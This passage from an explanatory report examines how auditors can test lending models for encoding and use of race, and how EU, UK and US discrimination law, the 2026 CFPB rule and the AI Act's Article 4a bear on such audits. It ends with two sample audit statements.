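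The same test can work for a variable with many values if enough people share each one, such as income rounded to the nearest $5,000. For exact income, the auditor can shuffle labels among people with similar incomes. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) bounds the extra false alarms this causes when the distributions of race and of the representation change smoothly with income. Narrower income bands cause fewer false alarms but leave fewer people in each band. Even so, under the paper's smoothness conditions, bands of two people reduce the test's power by at most a constant amount.

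A shuffling test that finds nothing may have missed information about race that remains within each outcome. To certify that little remains, the auditor needs an upper bound there too. Jovanović and colleagues explain that their procedure can supply one if the auditor applies it separately to people who repaid and people who defaulted. Among people who repaid, the certificate would limit how much more often any classifier using the code could deny one racial group than the other.

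## What discrimination law asks and how an audit could serve it

Discrimination law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States regulates how organisations treat people and how their practices affect people. It does not limit how well anyone could predict race from a representation, which is what a certificate bounds. Findings about a model's internals therefore matter mainly as evidence about treatment or effects.

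### Direct and indirect discrimination

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 forbids treating someone less favourably "on grounds of" racial or ethnic origin. The UK's Equality Act 2010 uses "because of" a protected characteristic, and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) uses "on the basis of" race, sex and several other characteristics. Europeans call such treatment direct discrimination, and Americans call it disparate treatment. All three phrases require the characteristic to have played a part in the treatment, which is close to what an auditor means by saying that a model uses an attribute.

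A claim of indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, is based on a policy's effects. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under ECOA, describes such a claim in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025) as a challenge to neutral policies that disproportionately burden a protected group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma for certain jobs. Datta and colleagues note that the diploma had little to do with competence in those jobs. A defendant can win a disparate-impact case by justifying the policy, for example as a business necessity.

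EU and US discrimination law differ most on intent. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, explain that direct discrimination in EU law requires no intent and can almost never be justified. US disparate treatment requires either intent or an explicit classification by the protected characteristic. Most scholars have therefore assumed that a US lender avoids disparate treatment by dropping the race field, unless someone chose the remaining inputs to hurt a group.

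| Type of claim | Encoding | Use | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (EU, UK) | Not enough | Required, without intent | Not required |
| Disparate treatment (US) | Not enough | Required, with intent or explicit classification | Can be evidence of intent |
| Indirect discrimination or disparate impact | Not required | Not required, but a policy must cause the gap | Required, and the defendant can justify it |

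### Does any regime forbid encoding?

None of these definitions refers to what a model represents internally. A ban on encoding protected attributes would be impractical because, as Datta and colleagues point out, it would rule out most machine-learned models. For example, a photograph reveals skin colour, but Weerts and colleagues note that a face recognition system trained on photographs need not use skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

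Data-protection law comes closest to an exception. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied the same restriction to data that reveal a sensitive characteristic indirectly, in a case where publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal sexual orientation. The restriction might also cover a lender's stored representations if a probe can recover race from them. But it might then cover surnames and postcodes too, which lenders can hardly avoid processing, so a court would probably require more than a successful probe.

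### When a proxy makes discrimination direct

Weerts and colleagues split a claim of direct discrimination by proxy into two steps. The claimant must show that a criterion in the model is "inextricably linked" to the protected characteristic (proxy capacity), and that the criterion led the model to treat the claimant less favourably (proxy use). This test resembles the technical definition of proxy use, but the law requires a much tighter link than any AUROC threshold does.

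In the standard UK case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The policy never mentioned sex, but it charged men aged 60 to 64 and let women of the same age in free. UK courts look for this kind of "exact correspondence", in which everyone the criterion disadvantages has the characteristic, although many people with the characteristic may not be disadvantaged.

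The EU's Court of Justice has been looser and not very consistent. It held in 2021 that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could be direct religious discrimination, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), a lender had asked a car-loan customer born outside the EU for extra proof of identity, and the court refused to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin.

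Weerts and colleagues infer from the cases that direct discrimination requires a deterministic relationship between the criterion and the protected characteristic, meaning that the criterion would not have applied to this person but for the characteristic. If the two are only correlated, the claim is for indirect discrimination, which the defendant can try to justify.

For each latent that affects decisions, the auditor should therefore calculate what share of the people it disadvantages belong to the protected group. AUROC doesn't measure this share, so it is the wrong way to rank latents here. The earlier latents that each fire for 2% of Black applicants and no White applicants have AUROCs of only 0.51, yet everyone they disadvantage is Black. A surname latent with an AUROC of 0.81 would fail the exact-correspondence test because it also fires for some White applicants. The Adult census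 data contain a real example. Weerts and colleagues measured the association between relationship status and sex at only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, but of the 2,331 people recorded as "Wife", 2,328 were women.

Even if everyone in a sample who shares a feature belongs to the same protected group, that may not be enough to make the feature a proxy in law. All 23 people from Laos in the Adult data were in the category "Asian or Pacific Islander", but Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept country as a proxy for race on this evidence. The sample is tiny, and nothing suggests that these people would have come from another country if not for their race. Evidence of such a causal link is also missing for the neighbourhood latents.

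A combination of criteria can qualify even when none of them does alone. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Neither having attended it nor being over 50 reveals a person's sex, but everyone who meets both conditions may be a man. Nobody knows how complicated a combination the courts would accept, which matters a good deal for neural networks.

When a decision relies on a proxy, the protected attribute needn't be the main cause of the decision, but it must have had a significant influence. Showing that the decision would have been different without the attribute isn't always enough. In one UK case, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship broke down. The employee argued that she would not have been dismissed but for her sex. The tribunal held that the breakup was the reason for the dismissal and her sex was only part of the background.

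#### Objections

The deterministic requirement is an inference, and Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that no court has stated it explicitly. Under this requirement, a claim of this type might fail even against a model that reconstructs race with an AUROC of 0.98 and penalises Black applicants, because the model would still misclassify a few White applicants and so would not meet the standard of exact correspondence.

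EU law may apply to such a model in another way. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had mounted its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. The Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons relating to ethnic origin, even though the woman who complained wasn't Roma. But this test depends on the decision maker's reasons. It was designed for human mental processes, and Weerts and colleagues leave open how it would apply to a model.

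Other critics object to the "but for" question itself. Nobody can change a person's race and observe the result, and some philosophers think that treating race as an attribute that can be changed on its own misrepresents what race is. An auditor who edits a model's race direction also has to decide what counts as race.

Prince and Schwarcz, two US legal scholars, instead distinguish proxy discrimination from ordinary indirect discrimination by why the proxy predicts the outcome. Membership of a support group for Huntington's disease predicts health costs only because it reveals a genetic mutation, so an insurer that uses it is discriminating by proxy. If a hiring model favours vocabulary that reflects education, and religious applicants happen to have less education, the harm is ordinary indirect discrimination. An auditor could partly test why the lender's proxy predicts repayment by checking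 whether it still does so among applicants of the same race. If it doesn't, its predictive power probably came from race.

### The US shift from effects to intent

The CFPB's final rule of April 22, 2026 removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on July 21. The new commentary covers neutral criteria only when a creditor intentionally uses them as proxies, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

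The rule may not last. One lawsuit to overturn it is pending in Washington, D.C., and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another on October 29. Rouzer (2026) describes the second suit from the plaintiffs' side in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may read the statute differently from the agency.

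A mortgage lender still has good reason to measure outcomes. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that the rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state laws on disparate impact, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. For other consumer loans, though, the question under federal law is now whether the lender used race or an intentional proxy for it.

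### Can internals show that a decision was because of race?

A claimant complains about one decision, whereas most experiments on models report averages. In the mortgage study with Black and White names, approval rates were almost equal, but in 12 pairs the model approved only the White-named applicant. Under EU or UK law, a real applicant rejected in this way could have a claim despite the similar approval rates.

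That evidence came from changing the name, which didn't require examining the model's internals. Internals become useful when the auditor can't change the cue without changing anything else, as with dialect, or when the lender says the model was responding to something else in the application. The auditor could then replace the claimant's race component with that of a similar White applicant and see whether the decision changes. The size of the replacement should be one that occurs naturally, unlike the amplified differences in the mortgage study, because a court has to decide about the loan the lender actually refused.

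In the US, the claimant also has to prove intent, and a lender's reasons for adopting a model can't be read from its activations. In *Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that intent requires adopting a policy because it will hurt a group, not just knowing that it will. An audit that found a neighbourhood latent penalising Black applicants would therefore not prove intent by itself. If the lender read the audit and kept the model despite having an equally accurate one without that latent, the claimant's case would be much stronger.

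### Could editing a race direction count as discrimination?

Some edits require knowing each applicant's race. Adding 0.4 to every Black applicant's score, as in the earlier example of erasure, makes race an input to the decision, and it is hard to see how a lender could deny that this is treatment based on race. Since 1991, US employment law has explicitly barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs on the basis of race.

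LEACE and affine editing are harder to classify because they apply one formula to everyone and need no race label at decision time. A lender could compare them to deleting the race field, since both aim to make the decision depend less on race. But the formula shifts each applicant's representation by an amount that depends on its position along a direction the lender built from race labels. Affine editing moves the average White applicant and the average Black applicant in opposite directions. If a White applicant is denied a loan because of the edit, they can argue that the lender changed their score based on an estimate of race.

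Under the test that Weerts and colleagues propose, this applicant would struggle, since the direction is only correlated with race. A US court might care more about the lender's purpose. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few minority firefighters had passed. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have exposed it to disparate-impact liability. Law360's *What CFPB Disparate Impact Proposal Means For Lenders* (2025) quotes a similar concern from the CFPB, that creditors might adjust neutral policies to reach particular outcomes for protected groups. The CFPB's 2026 rule also bars creditors from using race or sex to decide who can join special-purpose credit programmes.

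The same edit could be more or less defensible depending on why the lender made it. If paired applications showed that names affected the model's decisions, and the lender edited the model until they no longer did, the lender can say that it removed a use of race. If the lender instead kept adjusting the edit until approval rates matched, the lender looks much more like the city in *Ricci*. Making the change before deployment and keeping records of the paired tests would help in either case, though none of this settles whether the edit is defensible.

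### Permission to hold race labels

An auditor needs race labels to fit a race probe or an eraser, but the law often restricts such data. In the EU, the restriction covers racial origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, so an audit for sex is legally easier than one for race.

The EU relaxed this restriction in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could rely on the Act to process sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias. Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that deploy those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It does not require these newly covered organisations to test for bias. The National Law Review reported that the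 EU's data-protection bodies had asked in January for such processing to remain limited to what is strictly necessary, and the final text includes that condition.

Article 4a also requires the organisation to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not do, and to delete the labels once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A lender that retrains its model needs a new audit, but it may have had to delete the labels by then. The article also forbids other parties to receive or access the data, so an outside auditor would probably have to send code to the lender, whose staff would run the probes and return only totals and scores. This protects applicants, but the auditor has to trust the lender to run the code on the right data.

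UK law allows organisations to process data on race for monitoring equality, as long as they don't use it for decisions about particular individuals. US credit rules mostly forbid lenders from asking about race, except for mortgages, where lenders must collect it for monitoring. An auditor of US car loans or credit cards will therefore usually work with imputed labels, which are a poor basis for claims about encoding.

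### Who can demand statistics, and who can open the model

Bias-audit laws have so far focused on outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year. The auditor compares selection rates across sexes and racial groups, and the employer publishes a summary. The law doesn't require anyone to examine how the tool works internally, so an audit could miss a tool that uses race heavily but still produces equal selection rates.

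The EU AI Act offers more access, mostly to regulators. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and appoint independent auditors to help it. This is the clearest route to a model's internals in any of these regimes. But this power covers only systems the AI Office supervises, chiefly those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority would normally supervise a bank's own credit model. Such authorities can see a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks prove insufficient. The Act doesn't specifically mention activations. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation through the national authorities.

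Most of this does not yet apply to lenders. The EU's high-risk rules, which cover credit scoring, apply from December 2, 2027. They will cover a private lender's system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. In the US, someone who suspects a lender's model of discrimination would normally have to sue and ask the court to order disclosure.

### Two audit statements

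A lender might like its auditor to sign this:

"We searched 16,000 latents in the lender's model and found none that represents race. The model therefore does not encode race and complies with fair-lending law."

The evidence can't support either conclusion. Race may be encoded in the reconstruction error or across many latents at once, and a model can discriminate unlawfully through a neighbourhood feature that nobody labelled as racial. Weerts and colleagues designed their framework to flag possible discrimination, and they worry that it will be used to certify that a model is free of it.

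With suitable tests, an auditor could sign something like the following, in which the figures are invented:

"We audited the March 2026 version of the lender's mortgage model on 20,000 applications, using the race that applicants reported. The model encodes race, which the best of our five probes predicted with an AUROC of 0.74 at layer 20. In 5,000 paired applications, changing the name from typically White to typically Black changed the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.4). Replacing a mostly White neighbourhood's figures with a mostly Black one's lowered the approval rate by 1.9 points (1.4 to 2.4). Overall, the model approved 62% of White and 51% of Black applicants. We did not test dialect, other loan products or later versions of the model. We give no opinion on whether the lender can justify letting the neighbourhood figures influence decisions,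 as they do now."
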